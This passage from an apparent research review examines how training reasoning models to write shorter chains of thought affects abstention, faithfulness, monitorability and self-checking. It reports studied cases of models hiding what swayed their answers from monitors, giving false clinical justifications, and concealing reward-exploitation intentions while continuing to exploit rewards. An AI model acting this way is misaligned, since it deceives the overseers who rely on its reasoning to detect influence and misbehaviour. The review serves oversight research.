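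Few of these methods involve length pressure. The reward in *TruthRL* has no length term. On the logic puzzles, Reinforced Hesitation penalises responses longer than 4,096 tokens half as much as wrong answers, which gives a model nearing that limit a reason to abstain. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a special token that a model can choose at any point to end its response as an abstention, for a fixed reward. This can save tokens without a length penalty, because the model doesn't have to finish a failing attempt.

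Gu and colleagues come closest to combining the two. Their model must first judge whether a question is answerable and stop immediately if it decides it isn't. The reward is 1 for correct behaviour and −1 for abstaining on an answerable question. A length term of at most 0.1 applies only to failures. It rewards shorter responses when the model answers an unanswerable question and longer ones when it fails on an answerable question. They report that the trained models abstained in nearly all the cases where they detected missing information. That figure leaves out undetected gaps, so a model that detected only half of the gaps but always abstained when it did would score 100%.

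This length term never rewards a model for giving up early on a question it could have solved, so it avoids the main danger of a plain penalty. But it does nothing to shorten successful answers, where efficiency training makes most of its reductions in length. No published study appears to have added a penalty on the length of successful answers to a reward with λ above 0 and then tested abstention on hard but answerable questions. The arithmetic suggests that the model would abstain slightly more, since the threshold rises from 50% to 56% in the earlier example. But the model would also have less reasoning from which to judge its chances, and if it stopped before its attempt went wrong, it would have no reason to doubt that attempt.

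## Can a reader of a shortened chain of thought still see what produced the answer?

A reader of a shortened chain of thought can usually still see when a misleading cue has swayed the model. But the chain often becomes a poorer guide to how the model will answer similar questions, mainly because the model's answers become less consistent. The evidence comes from open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and some of it conflicts because researchers scored the chains by different rules.

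Faithfulness is how well the chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. Monitorability is whether an outside reader, human or model, can detect a given influence or behaviour from the chain. A chain that contains "the professor says C, so I'll go with C" is monitorable for that hint, even if most of the other steps did not affect the answer.

### The hint test

The usual test checks whether the chain of thought mentions a known influence on the answer. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a misleading hint, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. Among the responses that switch from another answer to C, the faithfulness rate is the share whose chain of thought mentions the hint.

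This rate doesn't show how often the hint works. If a hint sways 100 answers and the model mentions it in 60 of them, its influence on the other 40 stays hidden. If training made the model easier to sway and the hint changed 200 answers, the same rate would leave 80 hidden. The test also assumes that the hint caused every switch. A model that wavers between B and C may switch from B to C by chance, and the test would then count its failure to mention the hint as unfaithful.

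Arora and Zanette searched the chains for keywords such as "Stanford" and "professor", and found that faithfulness fell with their length penalty.

### Why two studies of the same models disagree

The MATS researchers tested the models that Arora and Zanette had published. When they counted mentions of the hint, the results matched the original ones within the margin of error for all but one model. They then had a language model judge whether each chain of thought stated that the answer depended on the hint. By this standard, faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger.

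The two standards differ on responses that say something like "the professor thinks it is C, but I must reason for myself" and then answer C. A keyword search counts such a response as faithful, but the judge does not. The invented figures below, for 100 answers that switched to the hinted option, show how one score can fall while the other rises.

| What the model writes about the hint | Before training | After training |
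|---|---|---|
| Gives it as a reason for the answer | 20 | 30 |
| Mentions it but claims to reason independently | 42 | 20 |
| Nothing | 38 | 50 |
| **Score by keyword** | **62%** | **50%** |
| **Score by judge** | **20%** | **30%** |

The judge's standard is closer to the definition of faithfulness, because a model that switches to the professor's answer while claiming to ignore the professor has given a false account. A keyword search would still count the mention. But any mention is useful to someone watching for outside influence, because it shows them where to look. In the example, the number of chains with no such mention rises from 38 to 50.

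The rates also varied quite a lot depending on whether the hint came at the start, middle or end of the prompt, so the MATS researchers had to try several positions before they could reproduce the original numbers. For their main tests they put the hint in the middle of the question, where it changed the most answers. Faithfulness rates from studies that place the hint differently are therefore hard to compare, even if the studies use the same models and scoring rule.

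### Shorter chains that mention the hint more often

The researchers ran the judged test on about 5,000 MMLU questions with the two models they had trained, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B. Faithfulness rose with the strength of the penalty and the number of training steps. Across models and checkpoints, it rose roughly in line with how much training had shortened the reasoning on MATH500.

The trained model's shift toward short responses explains only part of its rise in faithfulness. With the strongest penalty, about 59% of the rise in Qwen3-4B remained unexplained. Short responses might already have been more faithful before training, so the researchers took the original model's faithfulness rate at each length and calculated the overall rate it would have had with the trained model's mix of lengths. For example, suppose the original model is faithful in 40% of short responses and 20% of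 long ones, and a quarter of its responses are short. Its overall rate is 25%. If half the trained model's responses are short, the changed mix predicts 30%, and anything above that needs another explanation.

They also asked the models directly whether the hint had been a significant input. They worded the question two ways, so that admitting it meant answering "yes" in one and "no" in the other, to cancel any habit of answering yes. When its chain had mentioned the hint, the penalised model admitted using it more often than the original did. This held even when the penalised model was reading a chain that the original model had written, so the change isn't only in the text of the chains.

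The researchers found no convincing explanation for the rise in faithfulness. Among responses of the same length, those that contained "wait" more often were also more faithful. The researchers speculate that in some responses the model goes back and forth between the right answer and the hinted one, then cites the hint to decide between them. If so, the result is partly an artifact of this test. In all versions of Qwen3-4B, faithfulness peaked at about the same response length, so further shortening could push responses past the peak and lower faithfulness again.

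### Predicting how the model will answer a similar question

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three methods of training models to shorten their reasoning: Hou and colleagues' hard limit, Aggarwal and Welleck's target length, and the Kimi Team's group-based reward. They applied each method to Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think, using about 2,200 competition mathematics problems, which produced nine trained models. They ran the three target-length models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for 15 settings in total.

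Their measure of faithfulness doesn't use hints. It asks whether reading the chain of thought helps someone predict what the model will do next. A predictor, which is another language model, sees a question and the answer that the tested model gave. It then guesses how the tested model will answer a similar question, first without the chain of thought from the original question and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the chain provides:

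gain = (accuracy with the chain − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

For the original Qwen3-4B, the predictors were right 66.6% of the time without the chain of thought and 77.5% with it. The chain of thought added 10.9 points out of a possible 33.4, a gain of 32.7%.

The questions came from seven datasets. In six, the model predicts an outcome for a person from a short description, such as whether a patient has diabetes or an employee will leave. In the seventh, it chooses which group a self-driving car should spare. The predictors were three open models with 20 to 32 billion parameters.

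The results below show the gain, then the consistency of the model's answers. Consistency is the share of ten sampled answers to a question that match the most common answer.

| Model | Before training | Hard limit | Group-based | Target 512 | Target 1,000 | Target 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.8%, 90.9% | 29.6%, 91.3% | 33.1%, 90.9% | 30.6%, 89.4% | 26.4%, 89.3% | 25.3%, 87.8% |
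| Qwen3-4B | 32.7%, 89.1% | 29.0%, 87.9% | 23.0%, 84.9% | 24.6%, 88.0% | 24.3%, 87.1% | 26.4%, 86.2% |
| Olmo3-7B | 38.4%, 91.9% | 38.5%, 91.5% | 29.7%, 88.8% | 21.5%, 84.7% | 21.3%, 84.4% | 20.3%, 83.2% |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, and the exceptions include some large cuts in length. The group-based reward shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and raised the gain, while the hard limit shortened it by 42% with no loss. Chain length therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the gain falls. With a target of 3,000 tokens, Olmo's chains were nearly three times as long as Qwen3-8B's after group-based training, yet Olmo's gain fell by 18 points.

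The gain fell in 11 settings. Eight used target-length models, and the other three were among the six settings that used the other two methods. The target-length models also lost more accuracy than shorter reasoning can explain. With a target of 512 tokens, all three scored 68 or 69% on MATH500, compared with 89 to 92% before training, while the other two methods kept accuracy at 90% or higher. Olmo barely learned to follow its target, writing about 1,200 tokens on MATH500 when asked for 512 and about 1,400 when asked for 3,000, so its three target settings are nearly the same experiment.

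The drops in gain also look larger than their practical effect. For Olmo with a target of 3,000 tokens, the gain almost halved, but the accuracy of a predictor that had read the chain fell only from 77.9% to 71.8%.

### Why the predictions got worse

A model's inconsistency limits how well a reader can predict its answers, even with a chain of thought. If a model gives the same answer in 60% of its attempts at a question, even a perfect predictor will match it only 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore calculated the highest gain possible from always guessing the model's most common answer. This ceiling was 64 to 73% for the original models and fell in most settings, to as low as 47.1% for Olmo.

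They estimate that the lower ceiling accounts for more than half of the lost gain in 8 of the 11 settings. But in two settings, Qwen3-4B with targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, it explains only about a quarter of the loss, and the text itself seems to have become less useful. Across the 15 settings, changes in the gain correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). The correlation with consistency is partly built in, since consistency sets the ceiling on the gain.

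The clearest example is the diabetes dataset. The original Olmo model answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its chain of thought gave glucose as the deciding factor. After target-length training at 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its chains still presented glucose as the main risk factor, and glucose was still the most important factor in its answers, but the answers no longer followed it reliably. Their consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and the gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

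Training sometimes made answers more consistent. After target-length training, Qwen3-4B's consistency on a bank marketing dataset rose from 74.7% to 83–85%, and the gain rose by about 20 points.

Lost checks are one possible reason that shorter reasoning makes answers less consistent. If a model's first attempt leads to "no" 80% of the time and a check turns half of the remaining answers into "no", its consistency is 90% with the check and 80% without it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and predicting an outcome from a patient's description offers less to verify than a calculation does. They also compared each trained model with its starting point, not with a model trained in the same way without length pressure. Some of the inconsistency may come from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, as some of the shortening did in Arora and Zanette's control runs.

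*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) also links faithfulness more to uncertainty than to accuracy. It measured how far a model's answer depended on earlier steps that did not logically support it. Greater hidden dependence was consistently associated with greater uncertainty about the answer, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was right. A model trained to reason more briefly may therefore have become less faithful even if it keeps its benchmark score.

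Even before training, the chains were least useful on pairs of questions that the model answered differently, where a reader would most want them. Reading the original models' chains lowered the predictors' accuracy on these pairs by 2 to 3 points. In one pair, the patients differed only in genetic risk, and Olmo answered no when the risk was low and yes when it was medium. Its chain for the low-risk case set genetic risk aside and based the answer on glucose, so all three predictors wrongly expected another no. After efficiency training, the chains lowered accuracy on such pairs by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings.

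### Planted influences in the shortened chains

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also ran a more careful version of the hint test, which Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). It allows for answers that would have matched the cue anyway. Let P₁ be the probability that the model gives the cued answer when the cue is present, and P₀ the probability when it is absent. The share of cued answers that the cue must have caused is at least

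R = (P₁ − P₀) ÷ P₁

A monitor reads only the chain of thought and flags responses that the cue influenced. If it flags a share f of the cued answers, the score is

score = (f ÷ R, or 1 if that is smaller) × √(t₀ × t₁)

t₀ is the share of responses without the cue that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and t₁ is the same share for responses where the cue was present but the model answered differently. Suppose a cue raises the probability of an answer from 20% to 50%, so R is 0.6. If the monitor flags 45% of the cued answers and t₀ and t₁ are 0.98 and 0.92, the score is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 0.71. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

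One set of cues tested for sycophancy, or adjusting an answer to suit the user. For example, the model might give its view on clean-energy tax credits after reading a profile that states the user's politics, or emails and browsing history that reveal them. The trained models scored at most 0.08 below the original models, although some chains were 70% shorter. Even the shortest chains began by summarising the user's profile and connected it to the answer. The training also didn't make the models noticeably more sycophantic.

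The other cues were sentences added to 150 medical exam questions, claiming that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong option or that doctors most often chose it. Scores on these fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but by more than 0.2 for all three models trained to the 512-token target. With that target, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

The cue's influence was hidden in two ways. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B often left out the cue. The monitor found no use of it in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, compared with 6% for the original model. In one case, the cue named the wrong drug for a patient with a dangerous reaction after surgery. The original model gave the cue as its reason for choosing the drug, while the model trained to reason more briefly justified the same wrong choice on clinical grounds. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented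 it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on clinical grounds. The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. Arora and Zanette's keyword method would have counted these responses as faithful, but this monitor was instructed to classify them as hidden influence.

Some of the models also became easier to sway. The colleague cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by 0.21 in the original Qwen3-4B and by 0.31 with the 512-token target, so this model followed the cue more often while its chain of thought revealed its influence less. In Olmo, the effect of the claim about what doctors most often choose rose from 0.25 to 0.39 after group-based training. The monitorability score doesn't measure how often a cue works, so it understates the harm in these cases.

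Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that the loss depends on how much training shortens the chain relative to the original model's, not on its absolute length. The correlation with relative length is 0.68, but relative length can't be the only factor. On MMLU, Olmo wrote fewer tokens after group-based training (590) than with the 512-token target (783), yet the target caused the large drop on the medical cues. Lengths on the medical questions may have differed, but the target-length models had also lost much more accuracy, and a model that reasons badly may be worse at explaining itself.

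Lewis-Lim et al. point out that explanations differ in how many tokens they need, which may be why signs of sycophancy survived when the medical cues did not. A model can acknowledge a user's preference in one sentence, which a length penalty does little to discourage, while a medical diagnosis may take thousands of tokens to explain. But this doesn't fully explain the medical result, since a model could mention colleagues' opinions just as briefly. Another possible reason is that the sycophancy questions ask for advice to a particular user, so the user's profile is part of the task, whereas a medical exam question calls for a form of argument that doesn't include what colleagues think.

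### What other studies of length penalties found

According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, two earlier studies each tested a single length penalty and measured only monitorability. *Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect, but its models learned to reason in Chinese while exploiting flaws in the reward. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the word count probably missed most of this text. A length penalty can therefore make a chain harder for some people to read without making it meaningfully shorter.

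Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-Conflict* that length penalties reduce monitorability, and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalizing reasoning beyond a fixed length. Their result and the fall on the medical cues both show that length pressure can hide what influenced an answer. But the toy tasks don't show how often this happens at the penalties developers use, and most of the settings that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested showed only small losses.

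Penalising the content of a chain of thought is more clearly harmful than penalising its length. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised models for writing about exploiting the reward, and the models learned to hide the intention while continuing to exploit the reward. A length penalty gives models no such direct incentive to hide their intentions, because it penalises an admission no more than any other sentence of the same length.

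All these tests plant an outside influence and look for signs of it in the chain of thought. They don't show whether a reader can see what efficiency training taught the model to leave out, such as the code that the penalised model omitted without saying so in the refactoring task described earlier. A skipped check is even harder to detect, because a chain without one looks the same whether the model had good reason to be sure or simply stopped. The tests also use short questions. Lewis-Lim and colleagues wanted to test long tasks in which a model acts through software and pursues a hidden goal, but even 32-billion-parameter models couldn't complete such tasks reliably enough to evaluate.

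## Can reasoning be shortened without removing the checks that matter?

Judging by accuracy alone, reasoning on mathematics benchmarks can be shortened without removing the checks that matter. Methods that choose which text to discourage have shortened responses by roughly a quarter to two thirds, while accuracy changed by between −3 and +6 points. But nearly all of them use the correct answer to choose that text, and none of the studies measured whether the model still corrects as many of its own mistakes after training.

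### Penalising the text after the first correct answer

Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, penalise only what a model writes after it first reaches the correct answer. They start with imitation training, either on the shortest correct responses or on responses without the closing summary, and then use reinforcement learning. Let n be the length of the response in tokens, and k the number of tokens up to the point where the correct answer first appears. Leaving out a term for format, the reward is

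reward = 1 − (n − k) ÷ n if the final answer is right

reward = 0 if it is wrong

The reward for a right answer is therefore k ÷ n. Suppose the worked trace for 17 × 24 is 100 tokens long and 408 first appears at token 80. The check that caught the slip does not lower the reward, because it came before 408, but the second method at the end lowers it by 0.2.

The hindsight objection applies here too, because the model doesn't know while it is checking whether its first answer is right. Suppose that answer is right with probability p, and that a check taking up a share f of the response raises accuracy to p′ without overturning any right answers. The check costs f whenever the first answer was right, and nothing when it corrects a wrong one. It therefore pays only if

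p′ − p > p × f

The table applies this condition, which is not in the paper, to a check that catches half of the errors.

| First answers that are right | Accuracy with the check | Largest share of the response the check can take |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 80% | 33% |
| 30% | 65% | No limit |

The reward encourages checking on questions the model often gets wrong, which is sensible. But on questions it usually gets right, even a useful first check has to be very short to be worth the penalty. The penalty doesn't apply to text before the model states an answer, so the model can avoid it by checking its intermediate results there.

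Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen3-8B's responses shrank from 8,298 tokens to 5,918, and accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. Qwen3-32B's responses shrank by 40%, and accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%. The abstract gives slightly different accuracy losses for these two models, 1.6 and 2.5 points. The 7-billion-parameter distilled model's responses shrank by 26% with no loss of accuracy.

Rakotonirina and colleagues give an example from the 2024 AIME in which the original Qwen3-8B reached the right answer, 116, and then verified it seven times. After training with the summaries removed, it stopped at 116. They distinguish repeating the same calculation from solving the problem by a different method, which they regard as a real sanity check. They observed fewer sanity checks after training, which they say may affect performance. The reward treats both kinds of check the same, because both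 come after the first correct answer.

### Editing the response instead of penalising it

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in a right response the same credit, including the tokens written after the answer was settled. In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on correctness and format alone. They found that during training, its right responses returned to their final answer more often than its wrong responses to the same questions, so reinforcing the right responses also reinforced the repetition.

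Their method, Dynamic Rollout Editing (DRE), builds a shorter version of each response:

1. A program scans the chain of thought sentence by sentence for the first point where it can extract the correct answer.
2. From there on, the method adds the words "Final Answer" after each sentence in turn and lets the model finish. The first place where the model gives the same correct answer and ends its reasoning becomes the cut.
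3. The method deletes the reasoning after the cut and has the model write a new solution. If that solution is wrong, or if no cut works, it uses an unedited copy of the response instead.
4. The originals and their partners form one GRPO group. An accepted edit scores 1, any other right response 0 and a wrong response −1.

An original and its edit are identical up to the cut. DRE leaves that shared text out of the original's update, so the original's lower score discourages only the text after the cut. This avoids penalizing any correction the model made before reaching the answer.

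The scores don't depend on how much text the edit removed, though. If every response to an easy question is right and has an accepted edit, the edited half of the group scores 1 and the original half scores 0. Each original then gets an advantage of −1, whether its extra text was a 50-token check or 5,000 tokens of repetition.

The table gives average thinking tokens and accuracy across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and code. The GRPO column is a control with no pressure for brevity.

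| Model | Original | GRPO | DRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407, 71.8% | 16,739, 71.5% | 12,545, 72.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13,609, 63.6% | 13,365, 63.2% | 10,572, 63.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 14,572, 80.8% | 13,238, 78.7% | 10,979, 79.8% |

DRE shortened the reasoning by 22 to 28% and was about as accurate as the control or better. Wei and colleagues also trained with a length penalty like the Kimi Team's, which shortened the reasoning by only 2 to 6%. That is a weak comparison, because a similar penalty roughly halved the length of Qwen3-8B's answers to school problems in *Implicit Compression Regularization*.

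On a selection of AIME questions, most of the shortening came after the first correct answer, and the reasoning before it changed much less. The model corrects wrong first answers in that earlier part, so this is the best indirect evidence that any of these methods keeps most of those corrections.

### Scoring each step by its progress

A method can also judge each step separately by asking how much closer it brought the model to the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call their version SWAP. It splits the chain of thought into steps of about 350 tokens and, after each one, measures the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, averaged over the answer's tokens. Call this ℓ. The progress of a step is

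progress = ℓ after the step − the highest ℓ before it, or 0 if that is negative

The length penalty depends on the group. If T is the median length of the correct responses to the question, a response longer than T gets a total penalty of

P = (n − T) ÷ T

SWAP divides the penalty P among the steps. A step's share is proportional to e^(−g ÷ τ), where g is the change in ℓ since the previous step and τ is a constant, so the steps that helped least receive most of the penalty. Each step's reward is its progress minus its share of P.

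The table shows an invented chain in which the model makes a mistake, corrects it and then repeats the check. The probability of the correct answer is 5% at the start, τ is 1, and the response is 40% longer than the median, so P is 0.4.

| Step | Probability of the correct answer afterwards | Progress | Penalty | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the calculation | 10% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
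| Makes a slip | 2% | 0 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| Checks and corrects it | 90% | 2.20 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| Repeats the check | 92% | 0.02 | 0.06 | −0.04 |

SWAP then standardises the step rewards within the group. In a correct response, each token gets the usual GRPO advantage plus 0.3 times the sum of the standardised rewards for its own step and all later ones. In an incorrect response, the step rewards have no effect.

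A check that corrects an error therefore receives a large reward, while one that confirms a right answer receives almost nothing. This distinguishes between checks better than a plain length penalty can, but it still relies on hindsight. The last step in the table might have fixed the answer if the correction had gone wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested for this kind of value by altering the earlier steps, which SWAP does not do.

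On five sets of mathematics problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's responses became 64.3% shorter and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. The 7-billion-parameter model's responses became 51% shorter and its accuracy rose by 2.6 points. Li and colleagues also trained versions of the smaller model with parts of the method changed, and the results help explain these gains.

| Version | Accuracy | Average tokens |
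|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.7% | 9,775 |
| One length penalty on the whole response, no step rewards | 48.6% | 4,251 |
| Progress rewards, no length penalty | 52.5% | 5,726 |
| Progress rewards, penalty spread evenly over the steps | 53.4% | 4,676 |
| Full SWAP | 53.4% | 3,486 |

Training with the progress rewards and no length penalty produced 4.8 points of the 5.7-point gain in accuracy. Aiming the penalty at unhelpful steps made responses 25% shorter than spreading it evenly did, with the same accuracy. Accuracy on the AIME fell sharply when the weight on the step rewards rose above about 0.4.

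### Penalising the words of reflection

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, target checking more directly, by counting the words that usually accompany it. Their list includes "wait", "verify", "check" and "hmm", but also "but" and "however". Their method, ARLCP, extends Arora and Zanette's reward by splitting the penalty between these words and length:

reward = c × (1 − a × σ(z for words) − (0.2 − a) × σ(z for length))

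Here c and σ are as before, and each z compares the response with the correct responses to the same question. The weight a depends on how many of the listed words the response contains.

| Reflection words in the response | Treated as | a (weight on words) | 0.2 − a (weight on length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or fewer | Simple | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 41 to 80 | Moderate | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| More than 80 | Hard | 0.15 | 0.05 |

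Yu and colleagues use the number of reflection words in a response to estimate how difficult the question is for the model, because the models they tested wrote more of these words on harder benchmarks. But the estimate is made separately for each response, so the same question can count as simple in one attempt and hard in another. They also say the method permits more extensive reasoning on complex problems, but its formula penalises reflection words three times as heavily on those problems as on simple ones.

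This adjustment has a small effect. A right answer of average length whose word count is one standard deviation above the group's mean earns 0.89 if it contains 30 reflection words and 0.87 if it contains 90.

The experimental results support this. With the adjustable weights, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model wrote 53.1% less and gained 5.8 points of accuracy, averaged over five sets of mathematics problems. With both weights fixed at 0.1, it wrote 47.5% less and gained 5.5 points. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote 35% less and gained 2.7 points. When Yu and colleagues retrained the smaller model with Arora and Zanette's method, it wrote 58% less but gained only 1.4 points, so penalising the words may help. However, Yu and colleagues report no run without a penalty, and Arora and Zanette's control run showed that training without one can make this model much more accurate on GSM8K.

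The choice of algorithm mattered more than the adjustable weights. Like Arora and Zanette's method, ARLCP does not divide by the standard deviation. Training with the same reward under standard GRPO, which divides by it, cut length by 65% and lowered accuracy by 2.7 points.

The published counts of reflection words fell sharply, but a penalty on words makes these counts an even less reliable measure of self-checking than usual, because the model can drop "wait, let me check" and still do the check. In one example, the model's response shrank from 9,713 tokens with 115 reflection words to 1,479 tokens with 8, and the model still double-checked its steps before answering.

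### Using the model's own confidence

A model's probabilities may help identify which of its reasoning chains are worth keeping. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, searched among many partial chains and kept those with the highest average log-probability per token. The resulting chains were shorter and more often right. On 100 mathematics problems, the search raised a 7-billion-parameter distilled model's accuracy from 84% with ordinary sampling to 92%, and its responses were 24% shorter.

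The search is too expensive to run for every user, so they use it in training. Their method, SAGE-RL, works like this for each question:

1. It keeps two partial chains. For each one, the model writes four possible next steps, which gives eight candidates.
2. It keeps the two candidates with the highest average log-probability and repeats the process until it has two finished chains.
3. It adds six ordinary rollouts to make a group of eight.
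4. GRPO scores all eight on correctness, with no length term.

Training makes short, correct chains more common because the selected chains tend to be short and correct. The table compares the result with ordinary GRPO, listing accuracy first and then average tokens.

| Model and benchmark | Original | GRPO | SAGE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 91.6%, 3,871 | 92.0%, 3,219 | 93.0%, 2,141 |
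| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, AIME 2024 | 51.9%, 11,305 | 52.5%, 8,424 | 55.3%, 6,422 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | 94.4%, 5,640 | 93.6%, 4,470 | 95.0%, 3,015 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 67.3%, 18,342 | 66.6%, 13,981 | 66.6%, 10,052 |

These results are encouraging, partly because the comparison includes a proper control. However, a search for probable text may discard chains in which the model reconsiders an earlier step, because a change of direction is often an unlikely continuation. During training, the answer key penalises probable chains that are wrong, but without it the same search would select them along with the correct ones. Huang and colleagues did not examine whether their trained models correct themselves less often.

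Early exit is applied after training and relies on the model's confidence, so it needs no answer key. The stopping rule from Min and colleagues tests a trial answer only when the steps start to repeat. When they tested after every step instead, average accuracy on the 7-billion-parameter distilled model fell by 4.1 points. Removing the requirement that the trial answer have a probability above 0.98 lowered it by 6.5 points. A check that repeats the previous step should trigger the rule more readily than one that uses a new method, so the rule may spare the sanity checks that the penalty on later text discourages.

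Min and colleagues also trained the distilled model to stop at the points their rule had chosen. Averaged over three benchmarks, reinforcement learning with these stopping points gave 67.0% accuracy and 35% fewer tokens, compared with 65.8% and slightly more tokens for ordinary GRPO. Preference training cut tokens by 49%, but accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 49% to 45%. Both kinds of training used mathematics problems and again required the correct answers, to identify which responses were right.

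### Training the model to judge solutions

VeriThinker (Chen, Ma and colleagues) shortens reasoning chains by training a model only to judge solutions. In principle this is the most attractive approach, because a model that can tell sound solutions from faulty ones could use that ability to decide whether to stop or continue.

This method still needs labelled solutions for training, but it teaches the model a judgement it can apply to new problems, whereas the other methods teach it to write shorter text on problems like those it trained on. However, judging a finished solution differs from noticing a mistake in its own half-finished one. Shorter chains show that the model stops earlier, but we would have to test it on its own errors to know whether it stops in the right places.

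### What the model learns when nobody can mark the answer

The next table lists what each method needs during training, and the subjects other than mathematics in which its developers tested it.

| Method | What it needs | Other subjects tested |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty after the first correct answer | Correct answers | Science, common sense, code, long documents |
| DRE | Correct answers | Science, code |
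| SWAP | Correct answers | None |
| ARLCP | Correct answers and a word list | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects |
| SAGE-RL | Correct answers and the model's probabilities | General reasoning, code |
| Early exit without training | A trial answer it can compare | Science, code, questions about images |

These tests go beyond mathematics, but their questions still have answers that a program can check. They don't cover tasks like giving advice, summarizing a contract or planning a project. Rakotonirina and colleagues say that their reward can't be used for open-ended tasks because it depends on finding a correct answer in the text. A model trained with the reward will still be given such tasks, and its new habits will carry over to them.

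Those habits can't include the rule "stop when the answer is correct", because the model has no access to the answer key. It can only learn to stop in situations that resemble those where stopping was rewarded. Suppose a check takes 30% of a response and catches half of the errors. Under the penalty on text after the first correct answer, the check raises the expected reward only if the first answer is right less than 62.5% of the time. A model trained on problems where its first answer is right 80% of the time will learn to skip the check. If it carries that habit over to a task with no grader to reveal errors, where its first answer is right half the time, its accuracy will be 50% instead of 75%.

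Rakotonirina and colleagues found that their trained Qwen3-8B still wrote more on harder problems and kept its accuracy at all five difficulty levels of MATH500. The model had learned to adjust to difficulty to some extent, and that ability might carry over. But its wrong answers also got shorter, even though the reward penalises length only when the answer is right, so the model also wrote less in cases where more checking might have helped.

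How much the shorter reasoning transfers also varies by subject. DRE cut reasoning by 22 to 32% on the AIME but by only 8 to 17% on code. The penalty on later text shortened Qwen3-8B's answers on code and long documents by 8 to 14%. But ARLCP cut the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to general multiple-choice questions by 41%, more than its average cut in mathematics, and accuracy on those questions rose slightly, from 63.4% to 64.1%.

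Some methods from earlier sections depend less on the answer key. SURE requires information about whether a question can be answered and, if so, the correct answer, while Zeng and colleagues' preference training requires only pairs of responses in which the better one is also shorter. This preference training could extend to advice or summaries, but it relies on someone judging the shorter response to be better. People who prefer a brief, confident reply may not notice that it skipped a check.

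The published measurements cover accuracy, length, reflection words, repetitions of the right answer, and progress per step. None of them gives the share of wrong first answers that the model goes on to correct, which would help show whether useful checks survive shortening. Researchers could calculate this share from responses they have already collected. Wei and colleagues advise evaluating a shortened model in the domain where it will be used, especially where extra verification matters for reliability.
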